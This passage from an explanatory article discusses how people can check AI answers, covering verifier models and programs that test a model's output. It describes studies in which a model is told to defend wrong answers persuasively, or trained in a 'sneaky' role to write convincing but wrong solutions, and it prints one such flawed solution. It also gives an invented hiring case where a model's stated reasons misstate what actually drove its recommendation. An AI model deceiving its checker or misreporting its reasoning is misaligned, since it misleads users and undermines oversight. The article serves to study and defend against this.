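Acceptance was a useful sign of a correct answer in three of the five rows. In the third and fourth rows, the difference in acceptance between correct and wrong answers could be due to chance. On HLE, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its correct ones, so its approval was no reason to believe an answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims. A user who saw only one of these conversations would need the verifier's record on similar questions with known answers to tell whether its approval was evidence that the answer was correct.

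The figures for the first pair also differ between the two papers. Sedoc and colleagues report that the pair accepted 77% of questions and that 84.2% of the accepted answers were correct. The later paper reports 55% and 93.5%. Different runs or settings may explain the difference. In both papers, accepted answers were correct much more often than the rest.

In another test, the researchers gave Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9%), a difference that could be due to chance. Haiku had accepted 7 of the 47 wrong answers (15%) Sonnet gave when trying to answer correctly. Those 47 mistakes were probably on harder questions, which would also be harder for Haiku to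 check. A verifier that catches most deliberate errors may therefore catch a smaller share of unintentional ones.

These simulations do not test the two guarantees, because the verifier chose its own questions, followed no threshold and could accept an answer without challenging anything. The simulations also can't show how reliably people would carry out the checks.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

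Developers can also try to make checking easier by training the model that writes the solution. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They repeated two stages:

1. A small model learned to judge whether a solution was correct, using problems with known answers.
2. A much larger model practised two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the small model. In the "sneaky" role, it earned rewards for convincing but wrong ones.

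The sneaky solutions then became training examples for the small model in the next round, which made it harder to fool.

The researchers also asked 75 people to judge solutions, allowing 45 seconds for each. When training rewarded the large model only for correct answers, it began to solve each problem in several ways, its solutions became largely unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. After the researchers trained the model in the two roles, people judged its helpful solutions as accurately as those it had written before either kind of training, and more of its answers were correct.

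However, accuracy improved less than with training for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the two results as about 60% and 80%, respectively.

One sneaky solution was for a problem in which two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. It gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, rounded up to four gallons and charged each person $100. The correct result is 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. A reader who redoes the division will catch the mistake, but the rest of the solution is tidy and follows from it. In a small pilot study, people found sneaky solutions harder to judge as training went on, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study had design flaws.

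They also suggested letting the first model solve the problem in its own way and training a second model to rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee tried this with small, old models. The first model was right 57.0% of the time, and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Their version of the original method was right only 22.3% of the time. They did not test whether people could check the rewritten solutions more easily.

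A rewritten solution is an argument for the answer rather than a record of how the model reached it, and it can read well but still leave something out. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that each step may make sense while the text skips reasoning that only a stronger model could fill in.

### Programs that test a model's suggestions

A person would find it tedious to check 100 requirements in a schedule, but a short program could do it in a fraction of a second. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati recommends that the model suggest a solution and a separate program test it and send back any faults. For the conference, the program might report that Lee has two sessions at 10:15, and the model would then suggest another schedule. This repeats until a schedule passes, so any guarantee that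 the schedule meets the requirements comes from the program.

Kambhampati and his colleagues call this arrangement "LLM-Modulo" in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They also use models to translate plans into a form that the program can read and to help people fill in incomplete requirements. They judged models' planning to be poor based on the models of early 2024. An outside test would be worth running even on a much better planner's work, because that planner could still make mistakes and the program takes very little computing power to run.

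An organizer with a good checking program does not need the model's explanation. But the program tests only the requirements someone gave it. If nobody recorded that Lee's train arrives at 11:00, a schedule with Lee speaking at 10:00 will pass. Whoever writes the requirements has to know what a good schedule needs, just as someone who relies on Lean has to know whether the formal statement matches the question. For many questions, such as which of two people to hire, there is no such program.

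### Using an explanation that cannot be verified

When no program or random test can settle the whole answer, a user can still get something from the explanation if she treats its parts differently:

1. She looks up the premises, starting with those that would change her decision.
2. She turns each claimed reason into a prediction. If the model really relied on the reason, changing that detail in the question should tend to change the answer, while changing details the model called irrelevant should not.
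3. She gives the process report no weight as evidence for the answer.
4. She decides whether the confirmed premises support the answer, as she would if a stranger had written the argument.

Consider an invented case. A manager needs someone to run the payroll for 200 staff and gives a model the CVs of Dana and Chris. The model replies:

> I recommend Dana. She has six years of payroll experience and Chris has two, and experience matters most in this role. I compared their experience first and gave no weight to anything else.

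A reader can confirm the years of experience from the CVs and with former employers. The claim that experience matters most needs other evidence, such as how well earlier payroll staff did the job. The statement "I compared their experience first" is not evidence of which candidate would do it better.

If the recommendation was based on experience, swapping the years should make the model prefer Chris. The manager also notices that Chris's CV has an eight-month gap, which the reply does not mention. She tests both details and the order of the CVs, asking about each version 20 times, each time in a new conversation. She changes the dates on the CVs to match, so that the model does not react to an inconsistency she introduced.

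| Version | Model recommended Dana |
|---|---|
| Original CVs | 18 of 20 |
| Years of payroll experience swapped | 17 of 20 |
| Order of the CVs swapped | 18 of 20 |
| Gap removed from Chris's CV | 6 of 20 |

The prediction about experience failed, and removing the gap changed most of the recommendations, so the explanation was a poor guide to what influenced the model. The manager may have good reasons to ignore an eight-month gap, which could be due to illness or a new child. She would not have learned about its effect by asking the model for more detail.

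None of this shows that Chris is the better candidate. Dana has four more years of experience, and if the manager has reason to think those years matter, she can prefer Dana for them. But the manager should not count the model's recommendation as extra support, because it depended on something she would not have counted against Chris.

If instead swapping the years of experience had reversed the recommendation and the other changes had had no effect, the explanation would have predicted the model's behaviour well. She could then expect the model to favour experience in similar comparisons, but she would still need evidence that favouring experience leads to better hires.

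The manager also could not add up the passed tests as the organizer does. The organizer knows the smallest chance that a random check will expose a false claim, because her list of requirements is complete. The manager has no such list of the details that might sway a model, and "Dana is the better candidate" does not break down into requirements that everyone would accept. Zhang and colleagues leave contested judgements like this outside their guarantees. If the model also reacted to the name of Chris's school, these tests would not have revealed it. The manager would have to change that name to find out.
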